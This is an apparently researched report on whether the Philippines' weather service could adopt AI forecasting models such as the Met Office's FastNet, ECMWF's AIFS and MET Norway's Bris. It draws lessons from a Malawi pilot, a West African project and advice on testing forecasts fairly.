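FastNet 1.1 combines all three changes. Its overall error nearly matches that of the version trained on squared error, and it keeps the sharper detail, cleaner pressure patterns and better wind speeds. The developers call these results a proof of principle because they have not yet searched for the best settings.

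The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* presents the Ian and Ciarán results together, as evidence of better storm structure and higher, more accurate peak winds. But in the paper, the better peak winds come from the Ian test and the cleaner patterns from the Ciarán test. Only Ian was a tropical cyclone, the kind of storm that matters most in the Philippines, and one hurricane is weak evidence of how FastNet would handle typhoons.

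### The kilometre-scale version

A 104 km grid is too coarse to show which valley will flood. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experimental FastNet that simultaneously forecasts at points 1.5 km apart over the UK and about 31 km apart over the rest of the world. The two areas have separate encoders and decoders but share one mesh, so weather approaching from the Atlantic can influence the detailed UK forecast. The mesh points are about 110 km apart globally and 4 km apart around the UK. This version also forecasts rain.

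The developers trained three copies of this model that differed only in their loss functions. The first used squared error, the second used a version of the wave-pattern loss for the UK part of the forecast, and the third used wavelets, which are short ripples that each cover a small area. Because a wave pattern extends across the whole map, a loss built from such patterns can show that fine detail is missing but not where. A wavelet loss measures detail by size, direction and location.

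Each copy made a forecast every six hours for nearly all of 2023, up to ten days ahead. The developers compared the forecasts with measurements from 114 British weather stations, radar estimates of rainfall and the Met Office's own detailed analyses. One of their two scoring methods compares each station's measurements with the forecast for that exact place. The other also uses the surrounding grid points, so a shower forecast 3 km from where it fell doesn't count as a complete miss.

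The wavelet version generally did better on the neighbourhood scores, most clearly for wind. Its rain forecasts were sharper, and they matched the real frequency of heavy rain more closely than those of either alternative. It also largely removed the false patterns from the mesh, and it did better than the wave-pattern version on most measures. However, the squared-error version usually had slightly smaller errors at exact locations, especially for rain.

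All three versions still underestimated the most intense rain, even at short lead times. They also failed to reproduce the long streaks that moving showers leave on a map of six-hour rainfall. These would be serious weaknesses in the Philippines. The experiment compared ways of training FastNet, so we can't conclude from it whether FastNet forecasts British weather better than the Met Office's detailed physics-based model, and we can conclude even less about tropical rain.

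PAGASA could not simply move this model's detailed area to the Philippines, because the developers trained the UK part on three years of the Met Office's 1.5 km analyses. Somebody would have to train a Philippine version on an equally consistent record of Philippine weather.

### AWAKEN, the project that helps pay for FastNet

Chappell and colleagues wrote that the Alan Turing Institute and a Met Office project called AWAKEN fund FastNet's development. AWAKEN's money comes from the UK government's International Science Partnerships Fund, with support from the FCDO and the department responsible for business and science.

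The fund pays for British researchers to work with other countries on shared problems, so AWAKEN probably has some purpose abroad, but no known document gives its aims, budget or partner countries, or explains its name. In April 2026 the Met Office's *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)* page listed three programmes that the Met Office was running with this money, and AWAKEN was not one of them. One of the three was the Weather and Climate Science for Service Partnership, through which the Met Office has worked with PAGASA for years.

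No known source connects AWAKEN to the June partnership, and the FCDO did not mention AWAKEN when it announced the partnership. A connection is plausible, since the FCDO supports both and both involve the Met Office's work on AI forecasting. It would also explain why the FCDO gave the partnership no budget of its own, but that is a guess.

### What the Met Office has released

FastNet was not operational in late November 2026, meaning the Met Office did not rely on it for its official forecasts. The Met Office described its daily FastNet forecasts as a research trial and told visitors to its website not to base decisions on them. It was working to bring the model into its routine forecasting but gave no date. ECMWF had put an AI model into operation in February 2025, and Germany's national weather service also has one, called AICON.

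Anyone can nonetheless download FastNet 1.1. The Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global* describes it as an experimental release for research, such as comparing models or studying past storms. The card rules out operational forecasting, safety-critical decisions and public warnings, all of which PAGASA would want the model for.

PAGASA could probably use the model lawfully against its developers' advice, so the main obstacle is not legal. But it would then be responsible for warnings that came from a model whose makers had said it was unsuitable for them. The model card puts the trained model under the Open Government Licence, which lets people copy, adapt and sell what it covers as long as they credit the source. The scripts for running the model have a stricter licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers it over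 a network, to share the code. The header of the same page gives a different licence, CC BY 4.0, so the Met Office should clarify which applies.

The release also has practical limits. The model does not forecast rainfall. Its grid points are 104 km apart, so a typhoon's eye and the ring of thunderstorms around it would fit between two neighbouring points. The developers supply the model only for making forecasts and do not support retraining, so PAGASA could not easily adapt it with Philippine data. They also plan no updates to this version, because they are building a second one on Anemoi, a set of open-source tools for AI weather models that ECMWF develops with national weather services.

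The public FastNet would therefore be useful to PAGASA mainly for practice. Staff could learn to prepare the data, run an AI model and study its errors without paying for a licence. To make real forecasts, PAGASA would need the Met Office to supply something it has not yet made public.

### Faster and cheaper than what?

FastNet's published figures broadly support Brown's claim that AI forecasts are faster and cheaper, although the comparison with existing models is not quite like for like.

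Even training is cheap. The 104 km version took eight graphics processors 2.25 days, followed by 76 hours of training on chains of forecasts, or about 1,000 processor-hours if all eight worked throughout. The 31 km version took 24 processors almost eight days, or about 4,400 processor-hours. Chappell and colleagues needed 2,460 processor-hours on newer, faster processors for each kilometre-scale model. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, training would cost roughly $3,000 for the 104 km version, $13,000 for the 31 km version and $7,400 for each kilometre-scale model.

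These sums each cover only one successful run. They exclude the developers' pay, their many experimental runs, and the reanalysis, which ECMWF produced at its own expense. A country that wanted its own version would probably spend far more on specialists and preparing data than on computing.

Running a finished model costs even less. According to the Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute, FastNet 1.1 runs on one graphics processor and can also run on an ordinary processor. They give no running time, but Google DeepMind has reported that GraphCast, which has a similar design and a grid about four times finer, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's processors. On that basis, a FastNet forecast should take minutes at most. Renting a processor for a full hour four times a day would cost about $4,400 a year at the same assumed price.

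The physics-based alternative is much more expensive. It runs on the Met Office's supercomputer, which can perform 60 quadrillion calculations a second, according to Digital Watch's *Met Office and Microsoft debut AI-ready forecasting system*. The machine's £1.2 billion price also covers ensembles, detailed British forecasts and climate research, so it isn't directly comparable with the price of one graphics processor.

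Some of FastNet's speed also comes from its coarse grid. The Global Model's points are about 10 km apart, and a physics-based model with a grid ten times coarser would also need about a thousand times less computing. FastNet's advantage is that it matches the Global Model on most measures of large-scale weather at 100 km, where a physics-based model would lose a lot of accuracy. But FastNet gives values only every six hours and omits rain. Dunstan and colleagues describe a "substantial gap" between what AI models and operational physics-based models provide.

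Brown's claim is right about the technology, but the savings for PAGASA are less clear. PAGASA's own WRF models cover only its region and depend on a larger centre for the global weather around it, so a global FastNet would replace a physics-based model that PAGASA doesn't pay for. The savings would come from a detailed regional AI model good enough to replace the 3 km version of WRF, or from running many forecasts where PAGASA can now afford one.

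### The alternatives

ECMWF's model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Google DeepMind has published GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, and GenCast, which makes an ensemble. Bris comes from MET Norway, the national weather service. It has a stretched grid, with points closer together over the Nordic countries than elsewhere.

| Model | Distance between grid points | Ensemble | What others can obtain | Support |
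|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastNet 1.1 | 104 km | No | Trained model, for making forecasts only | No further updates planned; successor in development |
| AIFS | About 31 km | Yes, since July 2025 | Trained models, software and daily forecasts | In daily operation at ECMWF |
| GraphCast and GenCast | About 28 km | GenCast only | Code and trained models, released without permission for commercial use | Google's newer models come mainly as finished forecasts |
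| Bris | 2.5 km over the Nordic countries, 31 km elsewhere | In an experimental version | Open-source software built on Anemoi | MET Norway has worked with a foreign weather service to adapt it |

Running cost is a poor way to choose between them. According to Google DeepMind, GraphCast produces a forecast in under a minute on one processor, and GenCast takes about eight minutes on one processor for each ensemble member. Both are affordable for a national weather service. Detailed regional models need more memory, and each copy of the kilometre-scale FastNet used two processors during training, which is still a tiny fraction of a supercomputer.

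Ensembles matter far more than the choice of loss function. Changing the loss function makes a single forecast sharper, but not certain. In the rain example, the sharp forecast still puts the rain in the wrong cell half the time, without any indication that it might be wrong. Forecasters need to know about that uncertainty, and an ensemble could show it by putting heavy rain in one cell in half of its forecasts and in the other cell in the rest. Training a model to produce realistic ensembles also largely removes the blurring, as Dunstan and colleagues acknowledge. PAGASA could build an ensemble from repeated FastNet runs, but AIFS and GenCast are designed to produce ensembles.

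AIFS has the most generous licence, which allows any use, including commercial use, with credit to ECMWF. GraphCast's terms would probably allow PAGASA to use it for public forecasts but could cause problems if a company such as Atmo or Weathernews were involved. PAGASA already receives Google's cyclone forecasts through Weathernews, so it could compare them with another model's without running Google's software.

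Bris is closest to what the Philippines needs in the long run, because it combines global weather with local detail in one model. Outside researchers have already built on it. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026), by a team with members at the US weather agency NOAA, thanks the developers of Bris and Anemoi for sharing their work openly. A 2025 pilot in Malawi also started from Bris, according to the WMO. But its fine detail doesn't cover the Philippines, so for PAGASA it would need retraining on Philippine data, as would the detailed FastNet.

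The choice of model may depend on the support available, because PAGASA's specialists are already busy with other AI projects. ECMWF runs a joint machine-learning project with national weather services, and its *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes training and help with putting models into operation as part of the project. But the project is for ECMWF's member and co-operating states. Morocco's weather service joined in January 2026, according to ECMWF, while the Philippines belongs to neither group. The Met Office could provide this support instead. It has worked with PAGASA for a decade and says it is one of the national services exploring Anemoi.

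PAGASA would do best to start with AIFS, which already offers ensemble and rainfall forecasts, and to treat a detailed Philippine model as a longer project. The Met Office could help with both even if PAGASA never gets FastNet. AIFS, Bris and the next version of FastNet all use Anemoi, so staff who learn to prepare data and train a model with it could later switch between these models without starting again.

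## Supplying local data and running the model in a national weather service

A good desktop computer can run an AI weather model in minutes. Keeping it running every day for years is harder, because a weather service also needs fresh data from abroad, its own measurements, staff who can repair the system and forecasters who look at the results. The closest completed precedent for the UK partnership is a 2025 pilot in Malawi. A year after the pilot ended, Malawi's weather service was still testing its AI model and not yet using it for routine forecasts.

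### What a service needs every day

Most national services would download their initial conditions from a large foreign centre such as ECMWF, which publishes them free. ECMWF also develops Forecast-in-a-Box, a software package for running AI models on ordinary computers. Carton de Wiart, Cook and colleagues explain in *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) that the version built for Malawi needs nothing from outside except the daily download of initial conditions.

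The data must also arrive quickly. The team that chose AI models to forecast the start of India's 2025 monsoon wanted ones it could run promptly from data available in near real time. That ruled out the FuXi-S2S model, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026).

The download is fairly small because GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere, while a ten-day global forecast with six-hour steps contains 40. ECMWF's developers describe this as shipping the model instead of the data. The saving matters less to a service that only wants a finished forecast for its own region, since it can download just that part.

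Computing is no longer much of an obstacle. In the slides for their talk, Carton de Wiart and colleagues compared computing use in ECMWF's computer billing units. A physics-based forecast takes 180,000 units and an AI forecast takes 0.3. Producing the ERA5 reanalysis took 15 billion units, equal to about 83,000 physics-based forecasts, but it only had to be done once.

Staff are harder to find. A weather service needs people to notice when a download fails overnight and to update the software. Forecasters also need to know how to interpret a model's output, which is a separate skill. Malawi's weather service, the Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services (DCCMS), ran a five-day course on this in July 2025, which it describes in *Numerical Weather Prediction and Forecasting Tools Training for Meteorologists* (2025).

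The AI forecast has to fit forecasters' working routine. If the morning bulletin goes out at six and the AI forecast is ready at seven, nobody will use it, however accurate it is. It should also appear on the same screen as the other models' forecasts, because a busy forecaster may not open a separate website.

### Africa's missing measurements

A global AI model can run in a country with no weather stations. But local measurements, of which Africa has far too few, improve the initial conditions, provide training data and let forecasters check their forecasts.

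The WMO sets a minimum standard called the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON). Countries should have a land station roughly every 200 km that reports hourly, and a station every 500 km that measures the upper air, usually with balloons, according to WMO's *Africa Increases Designation of GBON Stations*. Upper-air stations should report every 12 hours. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund that pays for weather stations, reports in its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) that only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the upper-air stations meet the standard in the world's poorest countries and small island states. Across 39 countries affected by conflict or weak government, SOFF counted seven surface stations reporting.

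Germany has more reporting surface stations than the whole of Africa, according to Eos' *Building Better Weather Networks* (2025). Africa has less than a third of the stations it once had. War destroyed some networks. Rwanda had more than 50 active stations before the 1994 genocide and fewer than 10 afterwards, and took nearly 15 years to recover. The economic depression of the late 1980s and 1990s left other countries unable to modernise. Many of the remaining stations are in towns or along roads, so rural areas have the worst coverage. Many stations are also broken or report irregularly, according to WMO's *Closing the gap in observations*.

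Gaps in observations affect training first. Where a reanalysis has few observations to draw on, it consists mostly of a physics-based model's estimates, including that model's errors. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) attributes ERA5's known biases in African rainfall to this reliance on model estimates. An AI model trained on ERA5 will tend to reproduce these biases.

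Gaps in observations also make a forecast's initial conditions less accurate. According to SOFF, ECMWF's experiments suggest that if countries filled these gaps, forecast errors could fall by over 30% in Africa and by as much as a fifth in the Pacific islands. These experiments concerned short-range forecasts. In October 2025 SOFF's steering committee approved further work on forecasts one to five days ahead, on tropical cyclones and on AI models, so the 30% figure may not apply to AI forecasts. But Nath and colleagues point to growing evidence that AI models lose accuracy at least as steeply as physics-based models when observations are scarce.

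Results from FuXi Weather, an AI system that makes its own initial conditions, seem to point the other way. *FuXi Weather* (2024) reports that the system's forecasts over central Africa were useful for all ten days of the forecast period, compared with only about two days for ECMWF's physics-based model. But the test scored forecasts against a benchmark, and in a region with so few stations, any complete map of the weather is partly a model's estimate. A forecast can match such a map and still be wrong about the weather on the ground.

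That problem affects all forecast checking in Africa. With so few rain gauges, scientists usually rely on rainfall estimates that combine satellite data with the gauges available. Nath and colleagues scored three of Google's AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model against three such datasets. Over the whole continent, the AI models did better than the physics-based model on one dataset, and there was no significant difference on another. On the third, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology, a forecast of what is usual for the place and season. The disagreement came mainly from dry areas and partly from known faults in the third dataset. In rainy areas, the AI models beat the physics-based one on all three datasets, and the typical improvement across the continent was about 5%. A weather service could not be sure of getting this modest gain without reliable gauges of its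 own.

The Philippines is in a better position than most African countries. Tanzania had seven weather radars in 2024, the most in East and Central Africa, while PAGASA had 18 working in October 2026. But places such as Davao Oriental, with only a few ground stations, will have the same problems on a smaller scale.

### Four ways to get an AI forecast

A weather service can take finished forecasts from abroad, correct them locally, run a global AI model on its own computer, or train a version for its own country.

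| Option | Money | Skill | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive finished forecasts | Nothing for open forecasts, a fee for some commercial ones | Forecasters who know the model's habits | The supplier decides what to send and can stop |
| Correct foreign forecasts locally | A desktop computer and a few days of rented computing for training | A few machine-learning specialists, possibly at a partner university | The service needs the foreign forecast every day |
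| Run a global AI model locally | A powerful desktop computer and technicians' time | Technicians who can keep the system running | The service needs foreign initial conditions every day |
| Train a national version | Thousands of dollars of computing per successful run, and far more for specialists and data | A permanent team of specialists and meteorologists | The service can change the model itself but still needs foreign initial conditions |

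Running a global model locally does not make its forecasts more accurate. If PAGASA ran AIFS in Manila from ECMWF's initial conditions, it would get essentially the same forecasts, including those for typhoons, that ECMWF already publishes. PAGASA would still have good reasons to run the model itself, since it would control when the model runs and what it produces, and its staff would gain experience.

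Correcting a foreign forecast may do more for accuracy. The weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia have been using such a system for about three years. Both run WRF, the physics-based model that PAGASA also uses, but lack the computing power to run it many times for the longer forecasts. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, describe a neural network that corrects the rainfall in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble towards satellite measurements. A standard desktop computer without a graphics processor can produce 1,000 possible rainfall maps for each of seven lead times in less than half an hour. Training took one to three days per model on one graphics processor, which would cost about $70 to $220 at an assumed $3 an hour.

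ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts of daily rainfall in the region became worse than climatology after two or three days, but the corrected forecasts were still better than climatology after a week. Cooper and colleagues also applied a statistical correction to GraphCast, which made its forecasts about as good as ECMWF's corrected ones. So for East African rain, correcting the forecast mattered more than whether a physics-based or AI model produced it. The neural network has a serious weakness, however, above about 80 mm of rain a day, where it underestimated the chance of heavy rain even more than the uncorrected forecast did. A country worried about floods would need to fix that or use another source for forecasts of extreme rain.

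Only training a national version can build local weather into the model itself. This option also depends most on a long, consistent record of local measurements, so it is often hardest for the countries that would benefit most.

### The Malawi pilot

Malawi's pilot ran from April to October 2025, according to MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi*. Floods, droughts and tropical cyclones threaten the country, and about 80% of its workers are in agriculture. The pilot aimed to find out whether DCCMS could run an AI model itself and whether the forecasts would improve its warnings.

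MET Norway led the technical work. It adapted its model, Bris, and trained the Malawian staff. ECMWF supplied Forecast-in-a-Box and the initial conditions. DCCMS prepared its computers, tested the system and provided the forecasters' views. The WMO managed the grant from Climate Risk and Early Warning Systems (CREWS), an international fund.

MET Norway and DCCMS had worked together since 2019, when they began developing a weather app for Malawi, and MET Norway says the pilot could not have met its timetable without that existing relationship. The Met Office has a similar history with PAGASA, but not with the weather services of some other countries that the FCDO has in mind.

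Most of the money went on people. CREWS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4All)* (2025), the plan for the project, sets out a budget of $250,000:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| MET Norway staff, 1,751 hours | $126,000 |
| MET Norway travel and training | $24,000 |
| DCCMS staff, about four people for six months | $15,000 |
| DCCMS travel and workshops | $34,500 |
| Computing equipment and software for DCCMS | $18,000 |
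| WMO's fee | $32,500 |

Equipment accounted for about 7% of the total and MET Norway's staff for half. The staff's 1,751 hours are roughly one year of full-time work for one person. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) gives a somewhat larger total of 245,000 Swiss francs and an end date of June 2026. Either total is small by the standards of foreign aid.

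#### How the partners adapted Bris

MET Norway trained Bris in two stages. It first used 43 years of ERA5 data to train the model on the general behaviour of the global atmosphere. It then used three and a half years of more detailed data from ECMWF and its own Nordic forecasting system, as Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues describe in *Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*.

For Malawi, the team moved the model's detailed area from the Nordic countries to southern Africa. The team had no equally detailed record of Malawi's weather to start the forecasts from, so it interpolated global data onto the finer grid. Interpolation adds grid points but little information about conditions over a particular valley or along the shore of Lake Malawi. When Østvand and colleagues presented their results in 2026, refining the model with local data was still a planned next step. Much of what Bris had learned about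 small-scale weather therefore came from Scandinavia and was not well suited to forecasting tropical storms.

The computing worked well. A ten-day forecast took 19 minutes on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer that anyone can buy, and 8 minutes on a small Nvidia machine made for AI. It took 2 minutes on part of a data-centre processor in Norway.

An ensemble takes much longer to run. Fifty forecasts would take almost 16 hours on the Mac, at 19 minutes each, and nearly 7 hours on the Nvidia machine. DCCMS has been running the ensemble version of Bris with one member, which gives a single forecast and no estimate of its uncertainty. A service that wants a full ensemble will need faster hardware, a coarser model or ready-made ensemble forecasts from abroad.

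#### What the tests found

The heads of the two weather services called the early results comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based and AI models. Mtilatila and Skålin wrote in *AI for EW4All in Malawi* that the model seemed to forecast normal conditions well but needed to improve on extremes. They gave no scores. CREWS had planned an evaluation report and side-by-side runs against a conventional model, but no known public document gives the measurements.

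Østvand and colleagues described the faults more openly. In a case of heavy rain in December 2025, Bris spread the rain over too wide an area, and its winds may have been too weak. It also forecast temperature less well than the team had first thought. FastNet's developers found much the same faults when they trained on squared error. A handful of cases is too few to show how often these faults occur, and the team asked for more systematic evaluation.

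The best argument for the project is Cyclone Jude, which hit southern Malawi in March 2025, a month before the pilot began. DCCMS had a power shortage and could not run COSMO, its physics-based model, so it had no forecast of its own that day. An AI model could have kept running on a desktop computer powered by a battery or small generator, as long as the internet connection also held. In the team's later reconstruction of the storm, the ensemble version of Bris seemed to capture the rain better.

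#### What the forecasters asked for

The partners consulted DCCMS forecasters from the start through interviews, focus groups and storyboarding, in which people sketch how they would use a new tool. In *Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction*, Abdel-Fattah, Østvand and colleagues reported needs well beyond the technology, but did not publish the forecasters' individual answers.

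The priorities DCCMS later set out give a good idea of those needs. It wanted better observations, from instrument upkeep to data handling, and tools to link forecasts to their likely impacts so that people would receive and understand them. Neither is a request for another weather model. Mtilatila and Skålin also worried that cheap AI forecasts would increase the number of sources issuing warnings, and called for regulations and standards to limit confusion.

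#### What happened after the pilot

Bris has been running at DCCMS since February 2026, and forecasters there have begun sending comments to the developers. In July, DCCMS was still testing it alongside conventional models, especially for heavy rain, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026). SOFF was meanwhile spending $3.8 million, about 15 times the cost of the AI pilot, to repair four surface stations and install Malawi's first upper-air station in 15 years.

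The latest account dates from 19 November 2026. ECMWF had completely redesigned Forecast-in-a-Box during the year and was about to release a second stable version, according to ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026). Lucy Mtilatila, the director of DCCMS, said she looked forward to making the system operational. Østvand called the model "good enough for this pilot" and expected more adjustments.

By November DCCMS had been running an AI model for about nine months, but the partners had not yet shown that it improved Malawi's forecasts. If the Met Office starts similar work in Manila, it could reasonably expect a working installation within six months. Routine use within a year would be optimistic, although PAGASA would start with more experience of AI models than DCCMS had.

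PAGASA also doesn't need Britain's permission to begin, because anyone can download Forecast-in-a-Box, which already includes ECMWF's operational AI models. The next version of FastNet could probably run in it too, since it will use the same Anemoi tools as those models. Specialists' time is scarcer than software, and the Met Office could offer a year's worth of it, as MET Norway did for Malawi.

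### Project Cumulus in Ghana and Senegal

The FCDO and the Gates Foundation are already jointly funding a more ambitious project in West Africa, Project Cumulus, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The universities of Leeds and Cambridge work on it with a university and the national weather service in each of Ghana and Senegal. The Met Office and ECMWF are advisers, according to the University of Leeds' *CUMULUS Project*.

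#### Why West African rain is hard to forecast

Scientists developed most forecasting methods for the middle latitudes, where Europe and the United States lie. Much of the rain there comes from weather systems hundreds or thousands of kilometres across, which the Earth's rotation helps to organise. A model with a coarse grid can track these systems for days. Near the equator, the rotation has less effect on the winds, and much of the rain comes from thunderstorms that can develop within a few hours.

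A small number of organised storm systems bring most of the rain in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The day's large-scale winds and humidity may only loosely determine where those systems go, according to *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026). A model can therefore get the large-scale weather over West Africa right and still put the rain in the wrong district.

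Physics-based models with coarse grids cannot represent the storms directly, so they estimate the storms' effects with simplified formulas. Their forecasts of daily rain in West Africa are often no better than climatology, according to *Dynamics and Model Representation of Two Contrasting Extreme Precipitation Events* (2025). Using a grid fine enough to represent the storms directly generally helps, but it needs far more computing.

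AI models have done better, though mainly at short range. Nath and colleagues found that in the main rainy season, from June to September, AI forecasts one day ahead improved on ECMWF's physics-based model by more than 15% around Cameroon and Gabon. The advantage shrank to 2–5% at longer lead times. Sparse observations probably contribute to this decline, because errors in the initial conditions grow quickly where storms dominate the weather.

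#### How the project uses Aardvark and Aurora

Cumulus draws on two AI systems that members of its team helped to develop. One of them, Aardvark Weather, combines satellite images, ground measurements and existing forecast data to work out the state of the atmosphere. Most AI models rely on a physics-based system for this step. Aardvark can learn from regions with plenty of measurements and apply what it learns to regions with few, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI weather forecasting initiative to strengthen climate resilience in West Africa*. If this works in West Africa, Ghana and Senegal could rely less on foreign centres for their initial conditions, though they would still need data from other countries' satellites.

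Aurora is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on a broad range of data so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. Adapting an existing model takes much less data than training one from scratch, which helps where local records are short. The Cumulus team plans to use the methods behind Aardvark and Aurora to build new models for African conditions, so the two weather services may not run either one.

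The main aim is to produce forecasts two to six weeks ahead for farmers and fishing communities. Forecasts this far ahead cannot predict which day it will rain, but they may show that the rains are likely to start late, which could change what a farmer plants. The Philippines most needs short-range typhoon forecasts, so Cumulus is a better guide to building a local team than to choosing a model for the country.

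In 2026, researchers and forecasters from both countries spent four weeks in Leeds, according to the University of Leeds' *West African partners visit Leeds for key collaboration*. They added temperature, wind and humidity to the models' inputs, along with local knowledge, to produce more detailed rainfall forecasts. They also tried running the system on cloud servers. The team has until March 2027 to move from development to deployment.

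The University of Leeds defines success as a system in daily operation that partners in Ghana and Senegal own and run. That may be harder to achieve because the project's two research fellows work mainly at the universities in Ghana and Senegal and spend only part of their time in the weather services. Universities are good places to develop a model, but a weather service has to run it even at night and on public holidays, and the people who understand the system best may not work there.

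### The Abu Dhabi training course

From 22 to 26 September 2025, national forecasters from Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria took a course on AI forecasting in the United Arab Emirates. Staff from agriculture ministries were also eligible, since the aim was to produce forecasts for farmers. The hosts were the country's National Center of Meteorology and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which designed the course with the University of Chicago. The UAE's Presidential Court paid for it.

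Participants learned to handle weather data, check a model's forecasts and add local detail to coarse ones, according to MBZUAI's *Weather forecasting training program brings power of AI* (2025). Each received a laptop with several graphics processors, powerful enough to run AI models at home. This solves a common problem with training courses, that people cannot practise what they learned once they return to the office.

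The organisers plan to train 25 more countries. *India’s AI monsoon predictions ‘inspire investment’* (2025) reports that the University of Chicago has also received Gates Foundation money to compare existing models over East and West Africa. The comparison would help the forecasters choose between them. MBZUAI published its account on the first day of the course, so it covers the plans but not what participants did afterwards. Five days is probably enough to learn to run a model, but it is too short to learn to work out why one has stopped working. Malawi's forecasters had colleagues in Norway to ask when that happened.

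### How a working system falls out of use

When an AI model fails after the foreign experts leave, it is usually because something has changed and nobody has the time or knowledge to deal with it. For example, ECMWF replaced a measure of the energy available to storms, which the East African rainfall system used as an input. Cooper and colleagues retrained their network with a different input and kept the same accuracy. Without such help, a weather service might have had to switch the system off, or might have kept using bad data without noticing.

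That help often stops when the funding ends. The US aid agency, USAID, was a major funder of 3D-PAWS, a project that had installed more than 250 low-cost weather stations. When the US government closed the agency in July 2025, the project had to look for other money. African SWIFT, an earlier British programme in Africa, cost £9 million and ended in 2022. Some of its work survived, including FASTA, an app that uses satellite data to forecast storms over the next few hours, according to African SWIFT's *Project Background*. Forecasters in East Africa still use FASTA, which suggests that a simple tool with a clear use is more likely to last.

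Donors can also leave a country with equipment that doesn't work together. Eos found that Kenya's weather service receives data from several kinds of station, supplied by different organisations with different reporting systems. A service with three AI models from three partners could have the same problem, and PAGASA is already close to that position.

Staffing is the other weak point. In SOFF's projects, recruitment was delayed longer than any other part of building the weather services' capacity. People who can run AI models can also earn more elsewhere. If only one technician knows how to restart the system, it will stop when that technician leaves, and a laptop given to an individual may leave with them. Having someone abroad to ask for help makes this easier. SOFF pairs each country with an experienced weather service, and an employee of Austria's weather service told a SOFF official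 that colleagues in South Sudan write to him all the time with questions they previously had nobody to ask.

A system can also run perfectly without anyone using it. This is the hardest failure to see from outside, because the computer keeps producing forecasts and the project can report that it is operational. The signs are in ordinary records:

- Forecasts arrive late or not at all, and the gaps grow longer after the project ends.
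- The software is several versions old.
- The same one or two people fix every fault.
- Forecasters seldom open the output, and their written discussions of the weather never mention it.

A partner could check most of this before leaving. For one month, the foreign specialists would not intervene while the national service ran the model, repaired it and used it in its forecasts. At four runs a day, the partner could check about 120 forecasts to see whether each arrived on time and whether anyone opened it. If the service needs to call Met Office headquarters in Exeter every few days, the project isn't ready to end.

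## Testing the forecasts before anyone relies on them

An AI model can deliver forecasts on time every day but still be less accurate than the forecasts a weather service already has. Simon Brown of the Met Office said in June 2026 that machine learning could make forecasts more accurate. The evidence now strongly supports this for typhoon paths. It is weaker for tropical rain, and most AI models still underestimate the strength of the most intense storms. The main tests did not include FastNet, and none focused on the Philippines, so PAGASA would need to run its own tests.

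### How to set up a fair test

A test should begin with a decision that the forecast is meant to inform. A mayor who needs 24 hours to empty a coastal district has to know where a typhoon will come ashore at least a day before it does. A farmer may only need to know whether the rains will start this week or in three weeks. The same model could be good for one and useless for the other. PAGASA should therefore write down the decision, the lead time and the pass mark before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the new model look best.

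The test also needs weather from outside the model's training period, because a model may do well on past storms partly because its training data included them. FastNet 1.0 was trained on data from 1980 to 2021, and its developers have since compared versions of it on 2022, so the safest test years start in 2023. At two minutes per forecast, one machine could run four forecasts a day for three years of weather in about six days. Each rerun should start from the initial conditions that forecasters had on the day, not from a reanalysis.

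PAGASA then needs to compare the new forecasts with the ones it uses now, which include Google's cyclone forecasts as well as WRF, and with a baseline that requires no forecasting skill, such as climatology. If neither the new forecasts nor the current ones beat the baseline, it hardly matters which are better.

Developers usually score their models against a reanalysis or a forecasting centre's operational analysis of the weather, and the choice can change which model scores best. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. All four forecast temperature better when scored against the ERA5 reanalysis. Scored against ECMWF's operational analyses, three of them had errors 43% to 61% larger than the physics-based ensemble's at two days ahead. Those three were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from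 it. Weather stations and rain gauges provide a more neutral reference, although a gauge measures one spot while a model's value is an average over a grid cell.

The last step is to run the new model alongside the existing system for a season. This exposes late data, crashes and confusing displays, but it is a weak test of accuracy. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still predict the track better for at least 14 of a season's 20 cyclones about 6% of the time, by luck alone. Luck matters far more when the comparison covers only the few storms that make landfall. PAGASA would therefore also need the reruns of past seasons to judge accuracy.

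### Counting hits and false alarms

A hypothetical service covers a place where heavy rain falls on 20 days a year. It warns of 15 of those days and also issues 30 false alarms.

| | Heavy rain | No heavy rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| No warning | 5 | 315 | 320 |
| Total | 20 | 345 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of heavy-rain days that had a warning, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turned out wrong, here 30 out of 45, or 67%. (The similar-sounding false alarm *rate* divides the 30 by the 345 days without heavy rain and gives only 9%. Both go by the abbreviation FAR, so it is worth checking the formula.)

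The service was right on 330 days, or 90% of the year. A service that never warned anyone would have been right on 345 days, or 95%. The percentage of correct forecasts mostly reflects days when nothing happened, so it is nearly useless for judging forecasts of dangerous weather.

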